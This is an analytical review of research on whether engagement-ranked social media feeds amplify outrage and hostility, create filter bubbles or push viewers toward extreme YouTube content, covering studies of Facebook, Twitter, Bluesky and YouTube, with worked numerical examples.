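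Solomon Messing, who has worked as a researcher at Facebook and Twitter, focuses on how to measure the ranking's contribution. He compares the political links that a user's friends, pages and groups share with the links that appear in the user's feed, and then with those the user clicks. If the shared links are already one-sided, ranking didn't create that one-sidedness.

A large study of Facebook in 2020, by González-Bailón and colleagues, compared ideological segregation before and after ranking and reported that it increased. In *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* (2023), Messing replies that it increased only when the researchers grouped links by website, and that it stayed the same on average when they treated each story separately.

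An invented example shows how grouping items by outlet can increase measured segregation. Suppose that 100 liberals and 100 conservatives each have 20 political links available. Ten lead to a news site that only the user's own side reads, and ten lead to YouTube videos that only the user's own side watches. Every item is completely segregated. But if researchers treat YouTube as a single outlet, its audience is half conservative. The outlets a conservative's links lead to then have audiences that are 75% conservative on average, compared with 25% for a liberal's links. The difference, a common measure of segregation, is 0.50. If the ranking then drops half the YouTube links because Facebook's own videos load faster, the measure rises to 0.67, although every item people see is as one-sided as before.

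I find Messing's objection convincing as a point about measurement, but the average of zero conceals differences. Ranking slightly increased segregation for stories shared by friends and pages and reduced it for stories shared in groups. Messing also accepts that the available links don't purely reflect users' choices, because Facebook also recommends friends, pages and groups. He co-wrote the 2015 study by Bakshy and colleagues, and he now says its emphasis on individual choice ignored the possible influence of friend recommendations.

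Kristian Lum and Tomo Lazovich show how serious this can be in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Myth of the Algorithm* (2023). They simulated 100 users, each of whom posted a random number every round. The ranking showed users the posts closest to their own number but unfairly boosted a few arbitrarily chosen accounts. Users had a 5% chance of following each account they saw. After 50 rounds, the boosted accounts had gained so many followers that they also filled the chronological feed, and a comparison of the ranked and chronological feeds found no amplification. If the follow lists had formed under a fair ranking, the same comparison would have found that a large boost gave these accounts about four times as many views.

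Comparisons with a chronological feed can make users' choices look more important than they are, because earlier rankings may have shaped whom users follow. A better test is to rank the same candidate posts twice for the same users, once by predicted engagement and once by predicted stated preference. If users' tastes are enough to explain how hostile a feed is, the two feeds should be equally hostile. Measuring how much earlier rankings shaped the follow lists would require tracking new users from their first day.

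### What the word "engagement" leaves out

Narayanan's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, gives many reasons to think that "it maximizes engagement" is too coarse to predict much. Before 2012, for example, YouTube ranked videos by how likely people were to click on them, and misleading thumbnails became ubiquitous. It then switched to ranking by expected watch time. Both rules maximize engagement, but a video that viewers abandon after ten seconds can do well only under the first.

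Facebook's experience shows how much a single weight might matter. In 2018 the company introduced a scoring rule called "meaningful social interactions", intended to favor posts by friends and family over those by media companies and brands. The rule gave a reshare 30 times the weight of a like. In 2019 Facebook realized that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful content, and in 2020 it cut the weight of a reshare to 1.5 times that of a like. But comments kept a high weight, and divisive posts reliably get comments. Narayanan thinks the correction may have backfired as well, though he says nobody outside the company can know without more internal documents.

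Small changes to filters can also have large effects. Narayanan simulated a platform that makes users less likely to see a particular post. A 10% reduction barely changed the post's reach, but a 20% reduction cut it tenfold. The difference is so large because a post keeps spreading only while each reader passes it on to more than one new reader on average. If that average is 1.15, a 10% cut lowers it to about 1.04 and the post still spreads, but a 20% cut lowers it to 0.92 and the post dies out. Someone who knew the scoring rule perfectly but didn't know about a mild demotion could still be badly wrong about which posts go viral.

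Some rules multiply the score for reasons unrelated to the viewer's likely actions. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* (Messing, 2023) reports that Twitter could double the scores of posts by paying Twitter Blue subscribers for people who didn't follow them and quadruple the scores for people who did. In the earlier example with three candidates, a fourfold boost would raise the news report's score from 0.072 to 0.288 and put it above the friend's photo.

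Prediction errors can also keep a feed from maximizing engagement. Users engage with fewer than 1% of recommended posts on most platforms, and with a little over 5% on TikTok. Narayanan attributes these low rates to people's unpredictability and thinks the systems are much more accurate in the aggregate than for individuals. But a feed shows the posts with the highest predicted engagement, which will include many that the model has overestimated. If it overestimates how often quiet users reply to political posts, these users could get angry feeds that they hardly engage with, and the anger would be a failure to maximize engagement. Companies could check this by comparing predicted with actual replies for each kind of post.

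Researchers could test whether the details matter more than the general objective by comparing several scoring rules that produce about the same total engagement. If hostility differs greatly between them, the explanation has to include the weights, but if it stays about the same, "it maximizes engagement" is precise enough for this purpose. Studies that switch individual components of X's scoring on and off come close to this test.

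Narayanan only partly opposes the engagement account. He thinks many of social media's problems follow fairly directly from optimizing for engagement, and he doubts that engineers can control them by adjusting a few weights. But he rejects the choice between "people on Twitter are too negative" and "the algorithm rewards negativity", because he thinks such effects emerge from users and algorithms together.

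### Following and reposting without engagement ranking

Reposts can spread a post widely on a platform with no ranking, as they did on Twitter before 2016. Following and reposting alone might therefore produce some of the familiar problems.

Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, tried to answer this by simulating a platform with 500 users, each played by a language model. They based the users' personas on respondents to the American National Election Studies, a large survey of voters, and had a model write a fuller biography for each user. At each of 10,000 steps, a randomly chosen user could write a post about a news headline, repost something or follow another account. Users saw ten posts at a time, five from accounts they followed and five from accounts they didn't.

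Three patterns appeared in the basic version, averaged over five runs:

- Users mostly followed their own side. The simulation's measure of this averaged −0.84 on a scale where −1 means that every tie is within a political group, which implies that about 92% of ties were.
- A few users got most of the attention. The top 10% had 75–80% of all followers, and 10% of posts received 90% of the reposts.
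- More partisan users had slightly more followers and reposts. The correlations were 0.11 and 0.09, so partisanship accounted for only about 1% of the variation in either. In one run the correlation with followers was just 0.01.

Larooij and Törnberg attribute these patterns to a feedback loop. People repost what they react to emotionally, others find and follow new accounts through these reposts, and those follows determine what people see next. They conclude that the problems can arise without recommendation algorithms or engagement optimization.

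The basic version doesn't support that conclusion, because it did rank by engagement. The five posts from unfollowed accounts came from posts that others had reposted heavily. The relevant evidence is in the next part of the study, which tested six changes, including a chronological order for these five posts:

| Change | Inequality of attention | Following one's own side | Advantage of partisan users |
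|---|---|---|---|
| Show posts from unfollowed accounts newest first | Fell sharply | Did not fall | Grew |
| Give heavily reposted posts less prominence | Fell somewhat | No measurable change | No measurable change |
| Show more posts from the other side | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Favor posts that score well for empathy and reasoning | Rose slightly | Fell modestly | Shrank substantially |
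| Hide repost and follower counts | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Hide biographies when users choose whom to follow | Rose slightly | Little change | Little change |

With the chronological order, the most-followed user had 56 followers on average instead of 203. Engagement ranking therefore seems to have caused much of the inequality in this simulation, but not the political sorting or the small advantage of partisan users. Larooij and Törnberg suggest that extreme posts may stand out more when surrounding posts are ordinary. Favoring empathy and reasoning reduced the share of ties within political groups only from about 92% to 87%, even though the researchers made every change more drastic than a real company would.

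The simulation didn't measure how hostile the posts in a user's feed were, so it is better evidence about filter bubbles and the influence of extreme users than about outrage. Users' tastes also remain part of the explanation, because the language model chose whom each persona would follow and what it would repost. It may have exaggerated how partisan people are in making those choices.

Other research raises more general doubts about this method. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had language models play a repeated game in which two players can cooperate or betray each other. Describing the same persona in a bulleted list instead of plain prose reduced cooperation by 76 percentage points with one model and made almost no difference with another. They also simulated a social network of 100 agents with fixed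 opinions. When neighbors agreed slightly more at the start, the share of interactions within the same side rose from 46% to 54%, and whether an echo chamber formed depended on this initial level of agreement. Larooij and Törnberg did get the same qualitative patterns when they ran the basic version of their simulation with two other language models, but the amount of computation needed restricted how many settings they could explore.

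*Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) had a more encouraging result. It simulated 13,835 users reading real posts from X. Adding verified news to their feeds increased engagement with news, as it had in a comparable experiment with people, and the effect was similar in size relative to the amount of news added. But this is an easier test than predicting how a whole network will form, since it's unsurprising that people engage with more news when they see more of it.

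Simpler models that don't use language models also suggest that networks matter. *Cascades across networks are sufficient for the formation of echo chambers* (2021) finds that rapid sharing can be enough to create echo chambers when people trust the source. In *Echo chambers can emerge without algorithmic personalization or a preference for homogeneity* (2026), Törnberg models people who leave a community only when almost everyone around them disagrees. Each departure leaves the remaining dissenters more isolated, so more of them leave, and a mixed community can become very one-sided even though nobody wanted that. As an illustration, he reports that members of one Reddit community were more likely to leave if their language was further from the group's. The models show that these mechanisms are possible, but not how much of the sorting on real platforms they explain.

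Testing the network explanation requires changing the ranking for an entire community, because if only a few users switched to a chronological feed, they would still see what everyone else reposts under the old ranking. If the whole community switched and new users built their follow lists from scratch, the engagement explanation predicts that hostility and the influence of extreme users would fall, while the network explanation predicts that they would mostly persist.

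### Where the explanations conflict

Users' tastes are an input to any system that maximizes engagement, so evidence that tastes matter doesn't show that the objective is unimportant. It may not be possible to divide responsibility between the two. Suppose that people who don't like hostile posts see 5% hostile posts in both chronological and ranked feeds, while people who like them see 10% in a chronological feed and 20% in a ranked one. For the second group, turning off the ranking would remove 10 percentage points and removing the taste would remove 15. These add up to 25 points, more than the original 20, because the ranking has an effect only when the taste is present. Budak and colleagues could be right that demand matters more than algorithms even if ranking doubles the hostility these people see.

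Design details are mostly compatible with the objective too, since the weights a platform gives to different kinds of engagement are part of what the system maximizes. They become a rival explanation when someone claims that knowing the general goal is enough. Someone who predicts more outrage from "engagement" alone is assuming that the result holds for most of the weights a platform might plausibly choose.

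The sharpest theoretical conflict concerns personalization. Risco and Lleonart-Anguix (2024), in *Feed for good?*, model a platform that maximizes engagement and find that it relies too heavily on similarities between users and locks them into echo chambers. Törnberg finds that personalization can reduce segregation, because people who see less that annoys them are less likely to leave a mixed community. To test these findings, researchers would need to vary the amount of personalization and track both what people see and who leaves. If they looked only at the feeds of those who stayed, they could miss the effect on departures that is central to Törnberg's argument.

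## Whether engagement ranking amplifies outrage and hostility

The prediction that ranked feeds contain more hostile posts is the easiest of the five to test because it concerns only what a feed shows, not how it affects people. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023), an early independent test, compared Twitter's ranked feed with a chronological one and found that the ranking selected more emotional posts. But emotional posts aren't necessarily hostile, and readers may have wanted to see them. Two other studies go further. One asked Twitter users about the posts the company's ranking had chosen for them, and the other replaced the company's ranking with the researchers' own.

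### Twitter's ranked feed in February 2023

Milli and colleagues asked each of their 806 participants about roughly twenty posts, ten from the ranked feed and ten from the chronological one. For each post, participants rated how angry, sad, anxious and happy the author was, and how much of each emotion the post made them feel. If they considered a post political, they also placed it on a scale from far left to far right and said whether the author expressed hostility towards the opposing side and whether the post made them feel better or worse about each side.

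The ranked feed contained clearly more anger than the chronological feed. The next table shows how much more emotion it contained, in standard deviations (SD). By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 SD is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

| Emotion | Expressed by the author | Felt by the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Anger, political posts only | +0.75 | +0.37 |
| Anger, all posts | +0.47 | +0.27 |
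| Anxiety, all posts | +0.23 | +0.12 |
| Sadness, all posts | +0.22 | +0.09 |

Out-group hostility and partisanship (a post's distance from the political centre) each rose by 0.24 SD. Participants felt worse about their opponents after reading the ranked posts (by 0.17 SD) and slightly better about their own side (by 0.08 SD). These results held for left-leaning and right-leaning users separately, except that left-leaning users' feelings about their own side did not change significantly.

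Partisans may read anger into opponents' posts, so the researchers also had GPT-4, a language model, answer the questions about the posts themselves. GPT-4 has biases and couldn't see images or linked pages, but its answers showed the same overall pattern. The team tested 26 outcomes, enough for one or two to look significant by chance, but every significant result survived a correction that keeps the expected share of false discoveries to 1%. Participants were younger and more Democratic than American Twitter users overall. This could distort the size of the averages, but it couldn't create a difference between two feeds belonging to the same person.

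On this platform and in this month, the ranked feed was angrier and more hostile than the accounts people followed. By the usual standard, the increase in hostility was small, while the increase in anger among political posts was close to large.

### When retention and engagement predict opposite moods

The prediction that readers would feel happier and less angry, sad or anxious was the only one that failed in the study by Milli and colleagues. The reasoning behind it was that platforms keep the rankings that bring users back. The scoring rule leads to the opposite prediction for the three negative emotions, because it puts emotional posts first and readers may pick up some of each author's emotion.

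Happiness rose by 0.12 SD, but anger rose more than twice as much, and the retention argument was right about only one of the four emotions. Readers' own negative emotions rose roughly half as much as those that authors expressed, which fits the idea that readers partly take on the mood of what they read.

The weak step in the retention argument is probably the assumption that good moods lead people to return. Twitter's experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the ranked feed than with the chronological one, so the ranking seems to have done well on a measure related to retention while making readers angrier. But time spent is an imperfect guide to whether people come back, since someone can spend an hour on an argument and then delete the app. Participants also reported their feelings one post at a time, and a reader angered by three posts out of ten may still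 close the app in a good mood.

Researchers would need data on the moods and return visits of the same people to check that step. In any case, no one could predict moods from the goal of retention without adding a claim about human psychology, and the claim that seemed most natural led to the wrong answer.

### A feed built from what readers said they wanted

When asked which posts they wanted to see, participants rated the posts chosen by Twitter's ranking 0.06 SD higher than the chronological ones overall, but 0.18 SD lower when the posts were political. Critics of the platforms predict a gap between what people engage with and what they value. These ratings show that gap for political posts, but not for posts overall.

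Milli and colleagues used these answers to build a comparison feed of each participant's ten highest-scoring posts. A post scored 1 if the participant wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't, and the researchers broke ties at random.

Compared with Twitter's ranking, this feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety and more happiness, both in what authors expressed and in what readers felt. It was also less partisan and less hostile, but almost all of that reduction came from removing posts by the other side. The feed showed fewer attacks on the reader's own side but about as many on the reader's opponents. It did not significantly change how readers felt about either side.

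This result only partly supports the argument that users get what they want. The feed based on readers' stated preferences was less hostile than Twitter's, so their tastes don't explain all of the hostility. But the argument holds up well for attacks on readers' opponents, which readers chose about as often as Twitter's ranking showed them. The hostility that the ranking added against readers' stated wishes was mostly attacks on their own side. A system that rewards replies could well have this effect, because people often reply to posts that insult them.

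People's preference for their own political side may be more deliberate than other group loyalties. Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) studied groups defined by race or religion on Facebook in *Automating Automaticity*. Milli and colleagues report that, in that study, ranking by engagement increased people's exposure to their own group, while ranking by stated preference reduced it. On Twitter, with groups defined by politics, ranking by stated preference increased that exposure.

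A real platform might get a different result from the same idea. The experimental feed had the advantage of using each reader's actual answers about the posts it was ranking, whereas a platform would have to predict most of those answers from a few surveys. But the feed could draw on only twenty or so posts, about half of which Twitter's ranking had picked for engagement, so it may have had few civil posts by opponents to choose from. When the researchers used out-group hostility to break ties, instead of breaking them at random, the feed became much less hostile without showing readers more of their own side.

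### An engagement ranking that the researchers wrote themselves

In *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, Brady, Doyle and colleagues (2026) wrote their own rankings for Bluesky to test engagement ranking without a company's quality terms and boosts. They recruited 2,000 American users who identified as Democrats or Republicans and randomly assigned each to use one of three feeds for eight weeks around the November 2024 presidential election.

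For the engagement feed, the software first gathered the posts with the most engagement across Bluesky in the past day and the past week. It then looked for posts similar to ones the participant had engaged with before. It measured similarity by converting the text of each post into an embedding, a list of numbers that is close to the lists for posts with similar meanings. It put the posts that the participant seemed most likely to engage with at the top.

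The second feed, called "diversified extremity", started from the same predictions but adjusted the scores of political posts. It lowered the scores of posts that a Google classifier rated as toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to make someone leave a discussion. It also lowered the scores of posts by "superposters", people who had posted more than five times in 24 hours, and raised the scores of posts that made constructive arguments.

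The adjustments could be small. In a pilot version, the software multiplied the natural logarithm of a post's likes by a number between 0.965, for a purely toxic post, and 1.02, for a purely constructive one. A toxic post with 1,000 likes would score 0.965 × 6.91 = 6.67, the same as a constructive post with about 690 likes. In a simulated feed of 250 posts, this lowered the share of toxic posts from 4.3% to 2.8%. The difference was only about four posts, so the pilot was weak evidence that the method would work.

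The third feed, the control, showed posts newest first. Chronological baselines usually include only posts from accounts a participant follows, but the researchers sampled this feed's posts from all of Bluesky. Its mix of content closely matched what people were posting across the platform.

This design is a better test of the objective than an audit of a company's system, because no part of the engagement formula referred to outrage or politics. Because users were randomly assigned, their tastes can't explain the average differences between the groups. However, the ranking was much simpler than X's. It relied on popularity and similarity and had no separate weights for signals such as replies and reposts.

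### What the Bluesky feeds contained

The engagement feed's largest effects were increases in moral outrage and political content compared with the control. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) reports an increase of about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) reports a 57.3% increase for political posts alone after the election, which suggests that the figure of nearly 80% mainly reflects outrage. Political posts made up nearly a quarter of what people wrote on Bluesky, so a 57.3% increase would bring them to more than a third of the feed.

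The formula stayed the same, yet the amplification roughly doubled within weeks. Activity on Bluesky grew more than tenfold between August and December 2024, and people who joined after the start of September expressed somewhat more outrage than earlier users, though they were no more toxic. But a larger supply of outrage can't explain the doubling by itself, because it would have raised outrage in the control feed too. Outraged posts must also have become more popular relative to other posts. The objective predicted the direction of the effect in both periods, but the size of the effect depended on what people were posting and engaging with.

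The supplement to *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* also shows that posts by strangers were more toxic in every week than posts by accounts that participants followed. At the peak, 15.8% of strangers' posts were toxic, compared with 10.0% of posts from followed accounts. Most of the amplification of toxic politics seems to have come from signals of popularity across the platform, and less from the participant's own history. This fits the argument that very active users' reactions can shape what everyone else sees.

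The diversified feed contained less toxic, moralized, negative and political content than the engagement feed. Toxicity was lower in both strangers' posts and posts from followed accounts. The diversified feed also contained slightly less constructive content, even though its formula rewarded it. The researchers found two likely reasons. About 10% of constructive posts also expressed outrage, so the engagement feed promoted them. Superposters also wrote a relatively large share of both constructive and toxic posts, so ranking their posts lower removed some of each.

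Participants' beliefs about Bluesky changed in less predictable ways. Those with the engagement feed thought that people in their network disliked the other party more. Yet before the election, their estimate of how much of Bluesky's content was toxic was 3.75 percentage points lower than the control group's, although their own feeds contained more toxic content. They also underestimated how acceptable other users found toxic posts. William Brady, who led the study, suggests in Kellogg Insight that toxic posts often draw many objections, which make toxicity look unpopular.

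The feeds had no significant effect on participants' own posting, liking or sharing. This is weak evidence that they had no effect, because people in every group rarely engaged with moralized or hostile posts. For most kinds of content, the data could rule out only decreases of more than about 50–70% and increases of more than about 100–175%, so the study could easily have missed a 40% increase in engagement with outrage.

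Participants with the diversified feed enjoyed Bluesky more after the election than those with the engagement feed, and all three groups logged in about equally often. But the study required everyone to log in twice a day, so the similar login rates are weak evidence about whether people would keep using a calmer feed voluntarily.

### What the peer reviewers questioned

Brady, Doyle and colleagues submitted their plan to *Nature* before running the experiment, and the journal has published the referees' reports on both the plan and the results. The most probing objection was that measuring what the feeds showed sounded "almost like a manipulation check", meaning a check that the researchers had built what they meant to build. The team replied that moral and emotional posts needn't be toxic, citing shame-filled apologies and calls to collective action.

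The objection seems right about toxicity in the diversified feed, because the scoring formula in the supplement directly penalizes toxic political posts. This contradicts Kellogg Insight's description of that feed as reducing divisive content without instructions to moderate it. The objection is much weaker for the engagement feed, which was not designed to find outrage, so the increase there reflects which posts Bluesky users engage with.

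Another referee worried that the experiment would be a poor guide to ordinary social media use, because the researchers originally planned to recruit newcomers and give them anonymous accounts. The researchers resolved this concern by recruiting existing Bluesky users instead. But Bluesky still leans left and was attracting former X users, so its users may reward different posts than Facebook or TikTok users do.

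Dropouts could also have biased the results. Of the 2,000 people who enrolled, 1,834 used the assigned feed and 1,475 completed enough of the study to count. The dropout rate was 21.8% in the control group, 19.7% in the engagement feed group and 17.2% in the diversified feed group. These differences were not statistically significant, and the conclusions stayed the same when the researchers included people who had taken part less often.

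The referees also asked about the number of statistical tests and why the paper reported results separately for the periods before and after the election. The researchers corrected for multiple tests only in the exploratory analyses, including the one on moral outrage, whose conclusion held after the correction. They had listed the split by election period in the approved plan as a possible extra analysis, and the split explained the feeds' contents better than a single average did. I therefore put more trust in the finding that engagement ranking amplified outrage than in the exact figures of 37% and 80%.

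The classifiers also made mistakes. Two researchers checked samples by hand and found that the classifier for posts about social groups was right only 62% of the time. The team replaced it with a language model that was right 80% of the time, and the new labels suggested that the original analysis had understated the amplification.

### What a chronological baseline leaves open

Both studies found an effect in the same direction, despite using different platforms, formulas and baselines. On Twitter, posts in the ranked feed were angrier and more hostile than recent posts from the accounts people followed. On Bluesky, an engagement feed contained more outrage than the platform as a whole. This is good evidence that ranking by engagement increases exposure to outrage among American users of text-based platforms. The studies don't establish what happens on a video app that ranks mainly by watch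 time, and they don't provide a single figure for the size of the effect.

It is also unclear how much of the anger comes from the choice of candidate posts, before they are ranked. The Bluesky data on strangers' posts suggest that some of it may, because Twitter's ranked feed included posts from strangers and its chronological feed didn't. On Bluesky, the engagement and diversified feeds both drew on posts that were already popular. Even the diversified feed contained more moralized, emotional and group-related content than the platform average, which suggests that selecting popular candidates had already increased the share of such content before the final ranking.

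If so, changing the weights in the scoring rule would remove only part of the amplification. Measuring how much would require a feed that shows a random sample of the candidate posts, and neither study had one.

Comparing a ranked feed with a chronological one may understate how much engagement ranking amplifies anger, because earlier rankings may have made the chronological feed angrier too. Those rankings influence whom people follow, and Milli and colleagues point out that authors may also learn from them what to write. Prolific accounts could also make the chronological feed angrier, since they take up more of it and, at least on Bluesky, post more than their share of toxic content. If the Twitter study had used a baseline with the same number of posts from every followed account, that baseline might have been noticeably calmer, and the ranked feed would then have looked worse by comparison.

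## Whether engagement ranking creates filter bubbles or leads people to extremes

A feed can become angrier without becoming narrower, because some of the anger may come from opponents. People who worry about filter bubbles often treat three claims as one: that most of what users see comes from their own political side, that ranking makes feeds more like-minded than users' own choices would, and that ranking leads people to ever more extreme material (the "rabbit hole"). Each claim needs its own evidence. Someone whose friends all vote the same way will have a like-minded feed under any ranking, and a feed can be 90% conservative for years without becoming more extreme.

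### How like-minded Facebook feeds are

*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) uses data on every American adult who was active on Facebook in the summer of 2020. The research team included employees of Meta, Facebook's owner, but the academics had the final say over the analysis. A Facebook model estimated each user's politics, and the researchers scored pages and groups by the average politics of their audiences. They called a friend, page or group like-minded if it clearly leaned the same way as the user.

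The median Facebook user got 50.4% of posts from like-minded sources and 14.7% from sources on the other side. The rest came from sources that leaned neither way. About a fifth of users got more than three-quarters of their posts from like-minded sources, and slightly more than a fifth got less than a quarter. The figures were similar for people who used Facebook every day.

Feeds lean towards the user's own side, but most people also see a good deal from other sources. For the median user, political posts made up only 6.9% of the feed and news 6.7%, so a typical like-minded post might be a pet photo from a relative who shares the user's politics. These figures don't show how much of the one-sidedness came from the ranking.

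### What ranking adds to users' own choices

In a 2015 study, Bakshy and colleagues tried to separate the effect of Facebook's ranking from that of users' own clicks. They studied users who stated their politics on their profiles, and tracked which political and other serious news stories friends shared, which appeared in the feed and which users clicked. Compared with stories from their own side, opposing stories that friends had shared were 8% less likely to appear in liberals' feeds and 5% less likely to appear in conservatives'. After adjusting for each story's position in the feed, the researchers found that liberals were 6% less likely to click on the opposing stories they were shown, and conservatives 17% less likely. Ranking therefore mattered slightly more than clicking for liberals, and much less for conservatives.

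These effects are small. If a quarter of the stories that a liberal's friends share come from the other side, an 8% reduction lowers that share to 23.5%. But people who state their politics on Facebook are an unusual minority, and the company has changed its ranking many times since.

González-Bailón and colleagues compared the same three stages using 2020 data on 208 million American Facebook users. Political news was already highly segregated before Facebook ranked it, and segregation increased after ranking and again when users engaged. Messing disputes the increase after ranking. In both studies, ranking may have narrowed the news somewhat, but much of the one-sidedness came from the friends, pages and groups that users were connected to.

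Other evidence supports the same conclusion. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) interpret the 2020 experiment with chronological feeds on Facebook as evidence that personalization accounts for some, but not most, of the like-minded content. On Twitter, auditors even found less partisan sorting in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. None of these comparisons measures how earlier recommendations influenced whom users follow.

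### What happened when Facebook showed fewer like-minded posts

Nyhan and colleagues also ran an experiment with 23,377 consenting users. For three months around the 2020 election, Facebook ranked posts from like-minded sources lower for a random half of these users. The table shows what each group saw.

| Source of posts | Usual feed | Fewer like-minded posts |
|---|---|---|
| Like-minded | 53.7% | 36.2% |
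| Neither side | 25.6% | 35.9% |
| Other side | 20.7% | 27.9% |

More of the space freed by removing like-minded posts went to sources that leaned neither way than to opposing ones. The change had no measurable effect on any of eight political attitudes, including affective polarization, the gap between people's warmth towards their own side and towards the other. The researchers could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations. However, most participants had been using Facebook for years, and reducing like-minded posts for three months can't show the effects of seeing more of them for years.

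People's reactions are more informative about the engagement objective. Participants with the altered feed were more likely than the control group to engage with each like-minded post they saw, and less likely to engage with each opposing post. We would expect this if the usual ranking predicted engagement well. The like-minded posts that stayed despite the demotion were probably the most engaging, and the additional opposing posts had previously ranked too low to appear. Total time on Facebook did not change significantly, despite the large change in whose posts people saw.

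Uncivil posts also fell slightly in the altered feed, from 3.15% to 2.81% of views. On Twitter, by contrast, most of the hostility that ranking added against readers' wishes was aimed at their own side. Making feeds more politically mixed could therefore reduce incivility on one platform and increase it on another.

### What YouTube recommends

Critics of YouTube worry more about rabbit holes. In 2018 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci wrote that its recommendations seemed to "constantly up the stakes", leading from videos about jogging to videos about ultramarathons, and from Donald Trump's rallies to white supremacist rants.

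In *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues (2019) looked for a path to radicalization among 349 channels, comparing ordinary media channels with three increasingly extreme groups. The "Intellectual Dark Web" consists of academics and podcasters who discuss controversial subjects such as race and IQ. "Alt-lite" channels flirt with white supremacist ideas but deny supporting them, and "Alt-right" channels promote fringe ideas such as a white ethnostate.

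An analysis of more than 72 million comments found that people did move towards more extreme channels. Among users who had commented a little on Alt-right channels in 2018, 23.3% had started out on Alt-lite channels in earlier years and 7.6% on Intellectual Dark Web channels. Ordinary media channels never accounted for more than 6%. But comments can't show whether recommendations caused these moves.

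The researchers therefore collected over two million recommendations and simulated a viewer who followed five of them at random. Starting from an Alt-lite channel, this viewer came across an Alt-right channel about 4% of the time by following YouTube's recommended channels, but only about 0.05% of the time by following recommended videos. The second figure is probably too high, because the simulation ignored recommendations of videos from outside the 349 channels, and these made up more than three-quarters of the total. But the recommendations were not personalized, so a regular Alt-lite viewer might have received more extreme ones.

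In *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023) added personalization by training 100,000 automated accounts, each of which watched 100 videos from one of five political categories, from very left to very right. The first video on the homepage then matched the account's own category 58% of the time for very-left accounts and 65.5% for very-right ones. This is good evidence that YouTube recommends like-minded videos to someone who has watched only such videos.

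The evidence for a rabbit hole was much weaker. When the accounts followed 20 "up next" recommendations in a row, the average slant of the like-minded videos barely moved, from 0.77 to 0.79 for very-right accounts and from −0.75 to −0.79 for very-left ones, on a scale from −1 to 1. An earlier version of the study, *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer* (Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues, 2022), had described the recommendations as "increasingly radical". In the published version, the team reports finding no meaningful increase in ideological extremity.

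The published version does report that the share of recommendations from "problematic" channels rose from 1.2% at the first step to 2.5% at the tenth, and that 36.1% of accounts encountered at least one. The "problematic" category included QAnon and white identitarian channels as well as channels labelled "Socialist" and "Religious Conservative", so a problematic recommendation wasn't necessarily an extremist one.

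### What people watch on YouTube

Records of real viewing suggest an even smaller role for recommendations. *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2020) tracked the desktop browsing of 309,813 Americans from 2016 to 2019. In sessions of at least 20 videos, far-right videos were no more common towards the end, and if anything slightly more common at the start. If recommendations led people to extremes, these videos should have become more common during a session. People who mainly watched far-right news on YouTube were also about three times as likely as the average user to visit far-right websites.

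Of the views of far-right videos, 41% came from outside YouTube, 36% from another YouTube video, and 8% from YouTube's homepage. The homepage also contains recommendations, so recommendations could account for about 44% of these views. The true figure could be higher, because the researchers could not detect videos playing in background tabs. But the share of views that came from another video was larger for mainstream left-leaning videos, at 40%. Recommendations clearly matter on YouTube, but there is little sign that they matter more for extreme videos.

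*Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube videos* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2022) used browser plug-ins and found that people who watched such videos tended to subscribe to the channels already. In an earlier report by the same team, 9.2% of 915 people watched a video from an extremist channel, but fewer than 1% of the recommendations that people followed led to one. That report also found that many racially resentful viewers of these channels received recommendations for more such videos. Recommendations can therefore direct people to more of the videos that already interest them, even if they seldom create that interest.

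### The amplification paradox

Automated accounts that follow recommendations drift at least slightly towards niche or extreme videos, while real people mostly don't. *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, 2023) offers an explanation of how these findings can both be correct.

One simulation included 600 users and 600 videos on five political topics, from far left to far right. Far-left and far-right videos appealed strongly to a few users and hardly at all to the rest. The recommender used collaborative filtering, suggesting videos that similar users had watched. When new users clicked on suggestions at random, as many automated accounts do, far-left and far-right videos became more common in their recommendations, whatever kind of video the users started with. For users who started with one far-right video, the far-right share of recommendations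 rose from about 13% to 17% over 20 clicks.

The researchers then let users choose according to their tastes. On average, these users watched extreme videos less than they would have when choosing from the whole catalogue without a recommender. Most people ignored the extreme suggestions, so the system offered fewer. The result does not depend on the videos being political, and the researchers say that videos about Japanese carpentry might behave the same way. They tested only one set of parameters and present the model as a possible explanation.

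An invented example shows how an audit's verdict can depend on its model of the user. Suppose that 10% of the videos in a large catalogue are extreme. A recommender offers 20 videos at a time. After an ordinary video, one of the 20 is extreme, and after an extreme video, 15 are. If an automated account clicks at random, the share $p$ of extreme videos it watches settles where

$$p = 0.05(1-p) + 0.75p$$

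This gives $p = 1/6$, or about 17%. Since 17% is more than 10%, an audit would conclude that the recommender amplifies extreme videos.

Now suppose a moderate viewer is ten times as likely to choose any given ordinary video as any given extreme one, and an enthusiast has the opposite tastes.

| Viewer | Extreme share, choosing from the whole catalogue | Extreme share, choosing from recommendations | Amplification |
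|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks at random | 10% | 17% | 1.7 |
| Moderate | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.6 |
| Enthusiast | 53% | 91% | 1.7 |

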